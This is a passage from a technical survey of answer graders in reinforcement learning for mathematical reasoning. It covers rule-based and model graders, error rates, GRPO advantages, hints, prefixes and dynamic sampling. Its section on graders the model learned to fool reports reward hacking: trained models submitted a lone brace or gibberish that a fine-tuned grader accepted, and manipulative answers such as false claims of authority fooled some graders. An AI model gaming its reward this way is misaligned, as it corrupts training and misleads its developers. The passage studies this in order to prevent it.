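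The paper's own example contains an error that the conversion hides. The original question asks for the smallest x that satisfies x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, and the stored answer is 11 − 2√6. Completing the squares gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, so the correct answer is 11 − 6√2. The rewritten question asks for k + m + n, where k − m√n is the smallest x, and this sum is 19 for both the stored answer and the correct one.

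The conversion therefore treats some unequal answers as equal, as a faulty normaliser does. The grader gives the same credit for all 153 ordered ways to write 19 as a sum of three positive integers. The conversion can also treat equal answers as different. The rewritten question requires only that k, m and n be integers, and 11 − 6√2 also equals 11 − 3√8 and 11 − √72, whose sums are 22 and 84 instead of 19. To rule these out, the question would have to say that no square of a prime divides n. Someone still has to define a canonical form, but the definition now goes in the question, and the model has to apply it.

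Integers are also easier to guess than expressions, and the rewritten question reveals the form of the original answer. A model could guess a small sum without deriving anything.

A simpler policy is to drop questions whose answers are hard to parse. In *TinyV*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also did worse on hard-to-grade questions after training on DeepScaleR (55.8%) than after training on Big-Math (62.7%). On problems from the AMC, another American competition, it did better after training on DeepScaleR (56.6%) than on Big-Math (48.2%).

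*Reasoning over mathematical objects* offers a better-controlled comparison. The researchers generated three sets of questions on the same topics but with different kinds of answers, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each. They tested the models on AIME 2024 and on PrincipiaBench, a new benchmark whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions.

| Answers in the training set | PrincipiaBench | AIME 2024 |
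|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| Mathematical objects | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| Numbers | 27.3% | 27.0% |
| Multiple choice | 25.0% | 17.7% |

Training on numerical answers scored 2.3 points lower on PrincipiaBench than training on mathematical objects, with 87% of the gain, and scored higher on the AIME. Converting answers to numbers may therefore hurt performance less than the *TinyV* results suggest, although these questions had numerical answers from the start. Multiple-choice training did worse on both tests. The researchers suspect that it rewards working backwards from the options.

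Developers can use both formats. Averaging the parameters of the model trained on objects and the one trained on numbers produced a model that scored 30.0% on PrincipiaBench and 25.9% on the AIME.

### A model's verdict on rejected answers

In a hybrid grader, the rules grade every response first, and a language model sees only the responses that they reject. A response earns the reward if either of them accepts it. Suppose the rules reject a share f of correct answers, and the model also rejects a share f′ of those. Suppose the rules accept a share h of wrong answers, and the model accepts a share h′ of the wrong answers that reach it. The hybrid then has

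false negative rate = f · f′

false positive rate = h + (1 − h) · h′

Adding the model can only lower the false negative rate and raise the false positive rate. The rules give no protection against the model's mistakes, because the model rechecks every wrong answer they reject.

Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In their DeepScaleR sample, about 7% of the answers that Math-Verify rejected were correct, judging by the precision of random guesses. The small model accepted half of these, and 70% of all the answers it accepted were correct. Out of 100 rejected answers, it would therefore accept three or four correct ones and one or two wrong ones.

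They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with Math-Verify alone and to 57.3% with the hybrid. The hybrid added 5.1 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.3 on OlympiadBench, and it lengthened training by 25.7%. The gap between the runs did not close with further training, which is some evidence that false negatives can limit how well a model performs within a practical training budget. However, the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so chance may account for part of the gap. On general science questions, where Math-Verify recognised only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid's advantage grew to 3.6 points.

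*TinyV* fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to grade answers, using 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. Some examples came from real rejections by Prime Verifier, and a larger model wrote others, varying the LaTeX, the notation or the number of decimal places. The grader reads the question, the reference and the model's answer, and replies "True" or "False". Calling it only after Prime Verifier rejects an answer added 6% overhead to training. A version that reasoned before replying was too slow to be practical.

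| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, rules alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-grade questions | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

For the general model, the average gain shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.2 without the hard-to-grade questions. The training questions also favoured the remedy, because the researchers chose ones on which the rules had already produced false negatives.

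The way the tests were graded may distort the comparison. A language model graded the hard-to-grade questions, and language models had also labelled TinyV's training examples. Some of the improvement on those questions could come from the trained model learning to write answers that language models accept. The other three tests used Prime Verifier, which may have rejected correct answers in forms that TinyV had rewarded.

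### Graders that the model learned to fool

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned their small grader on verdicts. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its average recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But when they used it to train a model, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations while the quality of the answers collapsed.

The researchers detected this by sampling responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and having GPT-4o grade them too. The two sets of grades agreed at first, then diverged. The model had learned to submit either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish, and the fine-tuned grader accepted both. Even the run's best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% from rules alone. On the Skywork-OR1 questions, the fine-tuned grader lowered accuracy from 58.7% to 55.5%.

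To find out how common such weaknesses are, they tested a range of graders on 471 problems, using 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer. Fine-tuning had made their own grader more vulnerable to false claims of authority, raising the success rate of that attack from 21.7% to 35.0%. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but models specialised in mathematics were easier to fool than general ones. The attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time on average against Qwen2.5-Math-72B and 1.2% against the general model of the same size.

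The original small grader failed many of these tests too, yet the model never exploited it in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain how this can happen. An update can reinforce a flaw only if the model produces the offending answer and the grader accepts it. The expected number of rewarded exploits per step is therefore

responses per step × chance that the model produces it × chance that the grader accepts it.

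Models seldom produce such answers on their own. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 among 174,760 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and training the unmodified model led to no exploitation within 300 steps. To test the formula, they first fine-tuned the model to produce known exploits at chosen rates. The model then exploited its grader in 12 of the main runs. The formula correctly identified the first flaw it exploited in all 12, while the grader's acceptance rate alone did so in only six. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader was exploited in all three runs on hard questions, while the less accurate model it was fine-tuned from was exploited in one.

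Exploitation occurred only on hard questions. An accepted exploit gets a larger advantage when few other responses earn a reward, and in this experiment the advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard questions as on easy ones. The hard and easy questions also came from different sources, which may explain part of the difference. If difficulty is the main cause, a looser grader is most open to exploitation on the questions where accepting more answers would help most.

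A flaw is also more dangerous if it works on many questions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the false positive rate fixed and varied how many questions accepted the same wrong answer. Exploitation rose with the number of questions that shared the answer, but not when each question had its own copy of the model. With shared parameters, learning to give the wrong answer on one question makes the model more likely to give it on the others. A lone brace is the extreme case, because it can earn a reward on every question.

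One family of graders withstood both sets of experiments. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to output a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Huang and colleagues call such graders discriminative, and those that write out their reasoning generative. The 13 attacks almost never fooled the xVerify models that Huang and colleagues tested. When they trained a model with the 3-billion-parameter version as the grader, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7%. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation of the smallest version, even by models they had fine-tuned to produce exploits.

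Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer the text a generative grader writes before its verdict, while a discriminative grader writes no such text. They also suggest that training only to separate right answers from wrong ones teaches a grader to ignore irrelevant wording. The xVerify models also had their own training data, so these experiments do not show how much of the models' robustness comes from giving the verdict directly.

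### A model as the main grader

xVerify can also replace the rules altogether. It reads the complete response, so it extracts the answer as well as comparing it. To train it, Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 language models to questions from 24 datasets. GPT-4o labelled each selected response twice, and people checked the difficult mathematics and the disagreements. For each mathematical reference answer, the researchers also generated three to five equivalent expressions.

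On mathematics questions from datasets not used to train xVerify, its smallest version was 91.9% accurate and its 14-billion-parameter version 95.7%, compared with 94.8% for GPT-4o and 87.7% for Math-Verify. Running GPT-4o on the 6,122 samples of the main test set cost $13.09. At that price per sample, grading the 5.3 million responses in the R1-Zero run would cost about $11,000, and more if the responses were longer.

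In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), specialised graders were the most accurate but missed correct answers, while general models accepted more correct answers with a higher risk of false positives.

The advantage of a model over rules depends heavily on how hard the answers are to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* compares three graders on two training sets. DeepScaleR contains mostly short, numerical answers. The Principia Collection consists of about 249,000 generated questions whose answers are the six kinds of object in PrincipiaBench. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each combination and averaged its scores on eight test sets:

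| Grader | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection | AIME 2024 after Principia training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| General-verifier, a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model | 29.9% | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% | 22.7% |

The untrained model averaged 13.3% and scored 12.5% on AIME 2024. On DeepScaleR, replacing Math-Verify with a 120-billion-parameter model as the grader added only 1.8 points. On the Principia Collection it added 15.5 points, and the other two graders made the model worse even on the AIME, whose integer answers are easy to grade.

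General-verifier did worst in training, although it agreed with human labels on 83% of 168 difficult cases, compared with 6% for Math-Verify. The researchers had chosen cases on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, so the 6% is not an ordinary accuracy rate. Going by the published percentages, Math-Verify rejected 70 equivalent answers and accepted 88 that were not equivalent, so its usual precision may not hold on complicated mathematical objects.

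The researchers infer that even a slightly imperfect grader can badly damage training. Exploitation is a plausible reason for general-verifier's result, since Huang and colleagues had gotten it to accept several kinds of meaningless answer, but the scores alone cannot confirm this. GPT-OSS-120B had an unusual advantage because it had written the questions and supplied the reference answers by majority vote. Its success would be more convincing if the reference answers had come from another source.

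Running a strong grader at this scale takes a lot of compute. Each training step used 256 questions with 32 responses each, so a run of about 1,000 steps required grading about 8 million responses.

A model judge's habits can also affect how the trained model answers questions outside the training set. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied this in 814 training runs on factual questions. The models could answer or say "I don't know", and most of the judges had no reference answer. When a judge wrongly rewarded an answer, the model memorised it for that question, but this had little effect on new questions.

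When a judge rejected most of the correct answers in a category, the effect did carry over to new questions. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the trained model then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this type that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers took another set of verdicts and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers, the refusal rate on new questions rose from 5% to 90%. The effects of rewarding form also carried over, as training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

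Mathematics graders normally have a reference answer, and their rewards seldom give credit for abstaining, so these percentages do not transfer. The finding about form is more relevant to mathematics, where a judge's bias toward decimals or a particular notation could spread in the same way. Yue and Vance also found that the lost category was not visible in overall accuracy and abstention rates, so a developer should check a model judge's verdicts separately for intervals, sets, roots and other kinds of answer.

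### Weighing the two errors

In a large group where the grader accepts a share q of the responses, GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each rejected response −√(q/(1 − q)). A wrong verdict swaps one for the other:

| Share accepted | False negative: correct answer's advantage | False positive: wrong answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.23 instead of +4.36 | +4.36 instead of −0.23 |
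| 20% | −0.50 instead of +2.00 | +2.00 instead of −0.50 |
| 50% | −1.00 instead of +1.00 | +1.00 instead of −1.00 |
| 80% | −2.00 instead of +0.50 | +0.50 instead of −2.00 |

Both errors change the advantage by the same amount, but their effects depend on how hard the question is. On a hard question, a false negative gives a correct answer a small negative weight instead of a large positive one, so the model mainly loses a chance to learn. A false positive gives the large positive weight to a mistake. On an easy question, a false negative gives a correct answer a large negative weight, while a false positive gives a mistake only a small positive weight.

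False negatives also tend to decline during training if the model can learn a notation that the grader accepts. False positives can become more common, because updates reinforce a mistake that the grader accepts, and the mistake then appears in more groups and earns more rewards. This continues as long as the grader accepts the mistake more often than it accepts the model's responses on average. A rare false positive can therefore become the model's usual response, with the plateau or collapse seen in the arithmetic experiments. A flaw in the grader has no effect on training if the model never triggers it, even if an auditor can trigger it often.

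### The case for strict rules

This difference is the best reason to keep strict rules. Developers can measure a strict grader's false negatives before training and expect many of them to decline, but they cannot reliably find a loose grader's weaknesses in advance. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader scored higher than the original on a static test, and its training run looked normal for hundreds of iterations, so a short pilot would have missed the problem. Huang and colleagues also suspect that the original grader held up only because the model in training was too weak to exploit it. If so, a grader that is safe today may fail when a stronger model trains against it.

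Blocking known exploits gives little protection. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, each with an extra rule that blocked one flaw in the grader, and the model exploited another flaw in all four. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the flaw that the model had exploited first in the original run, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

The gains from this risk can be small. On DeepScaleR's short answers, a looser grader added 2.3 points in one study and 1.8 in the other. Developers can remove many false negatives more safely by stripping stray full stops and line breaks, stating the required format in the prompt, and correcting inconsistent reference answers. With these fixes, the grader is still a program whose results anyone can reproduce.

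The case is weaker if the model has no practical way to satisfy the rules, for example because the parser cannot compare two piecewise functions. The Principia runs show how much a developer can lose by using a weak grader on such answers.

### Matching the grader to the answers

Strict comparison after careful extraction and normalisation is usually the better choice for integers, simple fractions and multiple-choice letters. Rewriting a question is worthwhile if its answer has one clear numerical form, the new wording fully specifies that form, and someone has checked the original answer.

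A symbolic grader should come first for roots, intervals, sets and short algebraic expressions. If an audit of its rejections turns up many correct answers, a small discriminative model can review the rejected answers. This model should see the question as well as the submitted and reference answers, since the question determines whether order, units or simplest form matter. Before training, the developer should test the model with empty and meaningless answers as well as genuine mistakes.

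One safeguard is to send the grading model only answers that parse as mathematics. This would stop lone symbols and gibberish without a separate rule for each. But it would also again reject correct answers written in words, so it suits a dataset of formulas better than one of word problems.

For matrices, piecewise functions and long expressions, a strong model may be the only grader that recognises enough correct answers. The developer should then have a second, independent grader check samples throughout training, even after the reward appears to have settled. If the training reward rises while the second grader's scores fall, the developer should pause the run until someone has read the newly accepted answers.

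## Getting a signal from groups with no accepted answer

A better grader can avoid rejecting correct answers, but a model will still fail every attempt at some questions. Researchers have tried replacing these zero-reward groups, sampling more responses, changing the advantage formula, adding help to the question, and giving credit to some wrong answers. All of these methods assume that rejected responses are wrong, so they depend on the grader being right.

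### Discarding uniform groups

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which replaces uniform groups before they reach the update:

1. Draw a batch of questions and sample a group of responses to each.
2. Grade the responses.
3. Discard every group in which the grader accepted all or none of the responses, and put the others in a buffer.
4. If the buffer is not full, return to step 1.
5. Compute the advantages and update the model.

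Adding dynamic sampling raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of five successive changes to plain GRPO, which scored 30%. The developers added dynamic sampling after the other four changes, so its gain might have been larger or smaller on its own.

If a share u of groups is uniform, filling the buffer takes 1/(1 − u) times as many groups, or twice as many at 50% and 3.2 times as many at 69%. *DAPO* nevertheless reports little change in total training time. Generation time depends mostly on the slowest responses, so extra responses can run on otherwise idle hardware, and the model needed fewer updates to reach the same accuracy.

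Dynamic sampling keeps each batch full of useful groups, but the model still learns nothing directly from the discarded questions. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared DAPO, which uses dynamic sampling, with GRPO on two Qwen models. The share of questions with no accepted response was 34.5% with DAPO and 33.6% with GRPO for the smaller model, and 24.9% and 24.4% for the larger one.

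### Sampling until the grader accepts something

A question with a pass rate of 5% needs 20 responses on average to get one that the grader accepts, and a question with a pass rate of 1% needs 100. Sampling that many for every question would waste most of them on easy questions. AERO, the method in *Train Less, Learn More*, samples 8 responses to each question and reserves a shared budget of another 8 per question. For questions with no accepted response, it samples two more at a time until the grader accepts one or the budget runs out.

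For such a rescued question, AERO keeps only the accepted response and one rejected response, with advantages of +1 and −1. This also strengthens the update, because its multiplier σ is 0.242 with one accepted response out of 16 but 0.5 with one out of two.

AERO lowered the share of questions with no accepted response to 26.1% for the smaller model and 17.8% for the larger. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose only slightly over GRPO, from 34.0% to 34.5% and from 46.9% to 48.0%. Speed improved more clearly, with each step taking about half as long, mainly because the updates used an average of 4.6 responses per question instead of 16.

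Another option is to change the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts it for each question based on past results, so a question that has stopped producing mixed groups may get more varied responses. Neither approach helps if the pass rate is exactly 0 under every sampling setting.

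### Changing the baseline

Nie and colleagues stop comparing the responses in a group with one another. Their Sign advantage is

A = 2r − 1,

so an accepted response always gets +1 and a rejected one −1. This is the fixed baseline of 1/2 described earlier, with the result doubled.

Their theorem explains why lowering the probability of every response in a zero-reward group can help. Let p be the pass rate and ∇p its gradient, the direction in which a small parameter change raises p fastest.

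1. The responses in a zero-reward group are random draws from the rejected responses, whose average score vector is −∇p/(1 − p).
2. Each has an advantage of −1, so the average update from such a group is ∇p/(1 − p).
3. A group of G responses is all rejected with probability (1 − p)^G, so these groups contribute (1 − p)^(G−1) ∇p to the expected update.
4. The chance of at least one accepted response is 1 − (1 − p)^G, and its gradient is G(1 − p)^(G−1) ∇p, which points the same way.

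The average update from zero-reward groups therefore raises the chance that at least one of G responses succeeds, if p is above 0. The proof leaves out the limit on update size and the drift penalty.

The expected update from all groups together is 2∇p. At a pass rate of 0.05, zero-reward groups contribute about 43% of it with groups of four and 35% with groups of eight. However, a baseline of 1/2 makes the updates noisier than a baseline equal to the pass rate, although the expected update is the same. If all score vectors have the same length, the mean squared size of a response's contribution is about five times as large at a pass rate of 0.05 and about 25 times as large at 0.01.

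Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps and compared Sign with an advantage based on the group mean, as in GRPO:

| Test | Group size | Group mean | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K | 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| MATH-500 | 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| MATH-500 | 8 | 32.3% | 29.3% |

The GSM8K figures are averages over five to seven runs. With groups of four, Sign gained 45.4 points over the group mean, but doubling the group size gained 53.3. With groups of eight, Sign's advantage was 4.1 points. The MATH-500 results are too uncertain to show whether the gain carries over, because each result in the first pair comes from a single run and the three Sign runs behind the last row scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%.

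Much of the 45-point gap probably came from learning to finish in time and to write the answer where the grader checked for it, rather than from getting better at mathematics. In the more generous test described earlier, the untrained model already scored 81.4%, one model trained with the group mean scored 85.3%, and one trained with Sign scored 93.2%, so the gap between the two methods was about 8 points. Nie and colleagues did not compare Sign with dynamic sampling, so it is unclear which makes better use of the same amount of computing.

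AERO also makes a milder change to the baseline for questions where it otherwise gets no signal. It replaces the group's mean reward, k/G, with (k + 1)/(G + 2). If the grader accepts none of eight responses, the baseline is 0.1 instead of 0, and every response gets a small negative advantage. In a test of this change alone, average accuracy was 32.2%, compared with 31.8% for GRPO.

### Entropy and confidence

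Sign gives every token in a rejected response the same weight, although much of the reasoning may be sound. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge the individual steps in responses to 500 MATH questions. In the responses with wrong final answers, it judged 51.5% of the steps to be correct.

A method can treat tokens differently according to their entropy, which is high where the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. High-entropy tokens often mark a choice between lines of reasoning. When Yu and colleagues replaced the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in correct solutions, accuracy fell more than 3.5 times as far as when they replaced the 5% with the lowest entropy.

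RL-ZVP uses entropy to set token-level advantages in uniform groups, giving high-entropy tokens a higher advantage. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added it to a GRPO recipe and reports language-benchmark scores of 29.0 for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 47.5 for Qwen3.5-2B. The untrained models scored 25.2 and 45.3, but the gains include whatever GRPO contributed by itself.

*Beyond Entropy* (2026) isolates the effect better by training only on uniform groups. Its method, which estimates how likely each token is to be correct, beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. This fits the main weakness of entropy as a signal, which is that it shows where the model made a decision but not whether the decision was correct.

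Other methods use confidence to decide how strongly to penalise a response. LENS, which *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* also tested, penalises a wrong answer more heavily when the model is more confident in it. In rejected responses, Yu and colleagues' method, EP-GRPO, gives the strongest penalty to tokens on which the model has become more confident than its reference copy. In a uniform group, EP-GRPO takes the sign of the signal directly from the reward.

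### Hints and solution prefixes

If the model cannot solve a question, the trainer can make the question easier. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding the full reference solution to the prompt raised the pass rate on a set of hard MATH questions from 9.1% to 79.0%. Adding only the opening part of the solution, called a prefix, gave pass rates in between. Some length of prefix will therefore usually produce a group with both correct and incorrect answers.

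*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the prefix length during training. Its method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, aims for a pass rate of 50%, where the contrast between accepted and rejected responses is greatest. Every 10 steps, it lengthens the prefixes if the pass rate is too low and shortens them if it is too high. Harder questions get somewhat longer prefixes than easier ones. The model continues from the prefix, and the update covers only the tokens the model wrote. Over the last fifth of the run, the prefixes shrink to zero length.

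Qwen3-1.7B trained with prefixes of adjustable length reached 48.2% on 1,000 held-out questions without prefixes, compared with 30.1% when trained with GRPO using the same amount of compute. The compute total excludes the initial measurement of difficulty. Keeping the prefix length fixed during training gave 36.2%, so much of the benefit came from adjusting the length.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, train a second model to write hints. Their method, HiLL, works only on zero-reward groups:

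1. The hint model reads the question, one of the rejected responses and the reference solution, and writes four hints.
2. The software rejects hints that give away the answer or break other rules.
3. The main model answers the question eight times with each remaining hint.
4. HiLL scores each hint by how likely it is to produce a mixed group and how well the result should transfer to the question without the hint.
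5. The group from the best hint replaces the original group, and both models learn from their scores.

Across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 44.2% after training with HiLL and 41.1% after training with GRPO. Each HiLL step took about 2.6 times as long as a GRPO step, and 3.8 times as long for a weaker Llama model with more zero-reward groups. Both methods ran for 500 steps, so GRPO used much less computing.

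These methods need a reference solution as well as a reference answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, instead take prefixes from the model's own accepted responses, but they discard zero-reward groups, which have no accepted responses. A stronger model can also supply complete solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for questions that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each round, they fine-tuned the model on solutions to 20 of these questions before using GRPO. The share of test questions that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the untrained model.

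### Whether the help transfers

A model that learns to finish a half-written solution may still be unable to start one. HiLL measures how much an accepted response depends on a hint by its reliance, the logarithm of its probability with the hint minus the logarithm of its probability without it. If p_h is the pass rate with the hint and ρ the average reliance of accepted responses, Xia and colleagues prove that the pass rate without the hint satisfies

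p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ).

With p_h = 0.5 and a reliance of 2, the pass rate without the hint must be at least 6.8%. The inequality also means that a hint with low reliance can't make a nearly impossible question easy. If the model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts without help and half the time with a hint, the reliance must be at least ln 500, or about 6.2.

In practice, HiLL divides the reliance by the length of the response, so the bound no longer applies to the score it uses. Including this score raised the Qwen model's average from 42.7% to 44.2% and produced shorter, less detailed hints. One of these hints, about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, is short and contains little algebra but almost gives away the answer. It ends "yielding a result just above 25", and the diagonal is exactly 25.

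Agrawal and colleagues correct the update instead. Their method, Off-Context GRPO, samples responses with help, then multiplies each token's advantage by the token's probability without help divided by its probability with help. For whole responses, this ratio averages p/p_h for accepted responses and (1 − p)/(1 − p_h) for rejected ones, where p and p_h are the pass rates without and with help. If help raises the pass rate from 1% to 50%, accepted responses keep 2% of their weight on average, and the weight of rejected ones almost doubles.

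Applying this correction to whole responses makes the average update equal to the gradient of the pass rate without help. That gradient is zero when the pass rate is zero, so help cannot create an average signal where the original question has none. The algorithm instead corrects each token separately and limits the size of the changes, so tokens that the help barely affected keep most of their weight.

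The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 595 MATH questions, each of which it had failed 64 times. With the correction, the model averaged 31.7% on three other benchmarks, compared with 27.8% for GRPO and 30.3% for the best method without the correction. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one uncorrected prefix method scored 16.4%, below GRPO's 17.6%, while the corrected version scored 19.4%. The smaller model's results come from single runs, but they suggest that transfer without a correction is less reliable in small models.

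AdaPrefix-GRPO relies on the gains from training with prefixes carrying over to questions without them, and it removes the prefixes at the end of training. Without this final phase, accuracy was 44.8% rather than 48.2%, so most of the benefit had already carried over. The trained model also solved about 17% of the questions it had failed in all 16 attempts before training.

### Partial credit

Partial credit gives some wrong answers a higher reward than others. *CADENCE* (2026) rewards wrong answers that are numerically close to the reference. In the first 100 steps of one run, this raised the share of responses with a reward above zero from about 49% to 55%.

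How close an answer is to the reference is a poor measure of the reasoning behind it. If the reference is 100, an answer of 99 may be a guess, while an answer of −100 may come from a sound solution with one wrong sign. Making the partial credit small does not help in a group with no correct answers, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only the answer of 99 earns credit in a group of eight, its advantage is +2.65 whether the credit is 0.01 or 0.5. As with a small format reward, the risk is greatest on questions the model never solves, where it could learn to approximate.

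*MC-GRPO* (2026) gives partial credit on GSM8K when an answer is numerically equal to the reference but written in another form. An identical answer earns the most. Suppose a group has one identical answer, three equal answers in another form that earn half the full reward, and four wrong answers that earn zero. Their advantages are +1.98, +0.54 and −0.90 respectively. Under exact match, the three equal answers would have received −0.38, the same as the wrong ones. Partial credit still favours one notation, but it doesn't penalise the others in a group like this. It works only when the program can parse both the answer and the reference as single numbers.

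A finer kind of partial credit scores each step within a response. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes rewards that give more weight to steps estimated to increase the chance of success and less to others. But if those estimates come from the same grader, they are all zero on a question where it rejects every answer.

### The same methods on a misgraded question

In the earlier example with the reference [2, 5), a strict grader rejects all eight responses, including three correct ones written as 2 ≤ x < 5. The methods treat those three very differently:

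| Method | Effect on the three correct responses |
|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | Discards them |
| Sampling more | Leaves them rejected and looks for a response written as [2, 5) |
| Sign advantage | Gives them −1, like the five wrong ones |
| Confidence-based penalty | Penalises them most if the model is confident in them |
| Hints and prefixes | Replaces them with responses that may copy the reference's notation |
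| Credit for numerical closeness | Gives them nothing, since they are not numbers |

Dynamic sampling does the least harm because it only discards the question. Sampling more responses can produce one in the accepted notation, but AERO then pairs it with a rejected response that may also be correct. If the model never writes [2, 5), the question keeps using up responses from the shared pool, which leaves fewer for questions that are actually hard.

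Sign makes all three correct responses less likely. If the grader never accepts a response to the question, these updates add only noise. If it sometimes accepts one, the theorem still holds, but p is then the measured pass rate, so Sign raises the chance of an accepted answer. If the true pass rate is 30% and the grader rejects 90% of correct answers, about 28% of the responses that Sign makes less likely are correct.

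This can still be useful when the model can avoid the rejections. In the GSM8K runs, the untrained model could solve far more questions than its strict score showed, and Sign helped to quickly reduce the share of groups with no accepted response, from 70% to 10% in one run. A confidence-based penalty is riskier, because a model's most confident answers are often its correct ones.

HiLL would show its hint model a correct response in the wrong notation as an example of failure. The reference solution contains the expected notation, so a hint such as "write the solution as an interval" could produce a mixed group. HiLL would also rate this hint as highly transferable. If the hint makes the notation 1,000 times as likely but changes nothing else in a response of 500 tokens, the reliance per token is only about 0.014, and the hint keeps about 95% of its score. The model would learn the notation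 after up to 32 extra responses, although adding one line to the original prompt could have had the same effect.

With Off-Context GRPO, a correct response that keeps the inequality despite the help can receive an even larger penalty than an ordinary rejected response. AdaPrefix-GRPO would treat the question as hard and lengthen its prefix. Beliaev says the method requires a reliable grader and did not test it with a noisy grader.

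A wrong reference answer is even worse. If the dataset stores 12 and the correct answer is 15, hints and prefixes lead the model towards 12, further sampling is a search for 12, and Sign penalises 15. Dynamic sampling leaves the question out of training until the model happens to answer 12.

As the model improves, misgraded questions make up a larger share of the zero-reward groups. If a method uses extra compute on every such group, a growing share of that compute therefore goes to misgraded questions.

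### Which checks should come first

The earlier checks for telling hard questions from misgraded ones should come before any method that penalises zero-reward groups or writes hints for them. Grading each reference answer against itself takes the least compute, because it needs no responses from the model. *MC-GRPO* skips a MATH question if the grading program cannot parse its reference answer, instead of giving every response a 0.

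When *DAPO* excluded responses cut off at the length limit from the update, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%. Penalizing every response in a group with no accepted answer would treat a sound but unfinished solution as a mistake.

A developer should then regrade the remaining rejected responses with other graders. This takes far less compute than sampling 32 new responses, and it can recover correct solutions the model has already written.

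Prefix methods can also help detect grading errors. If the grader still rejects every response when the prompt contains the complete reference solution, the difficulty of the mathematics is probably not the cause. Someone should read the responses to check whether the extraction, the comparison or the reference is at fault.

Until these checks are done, dynamic sampling is the safest default, as long as the software records the questions it discards. Extra sampling is reasonable with a limit per question. Hints and prefixes make sense for questions whose reference solutions someone has checked. Penalties for whole groups make sense only where an audit finds few correct answers among the rejected ones.
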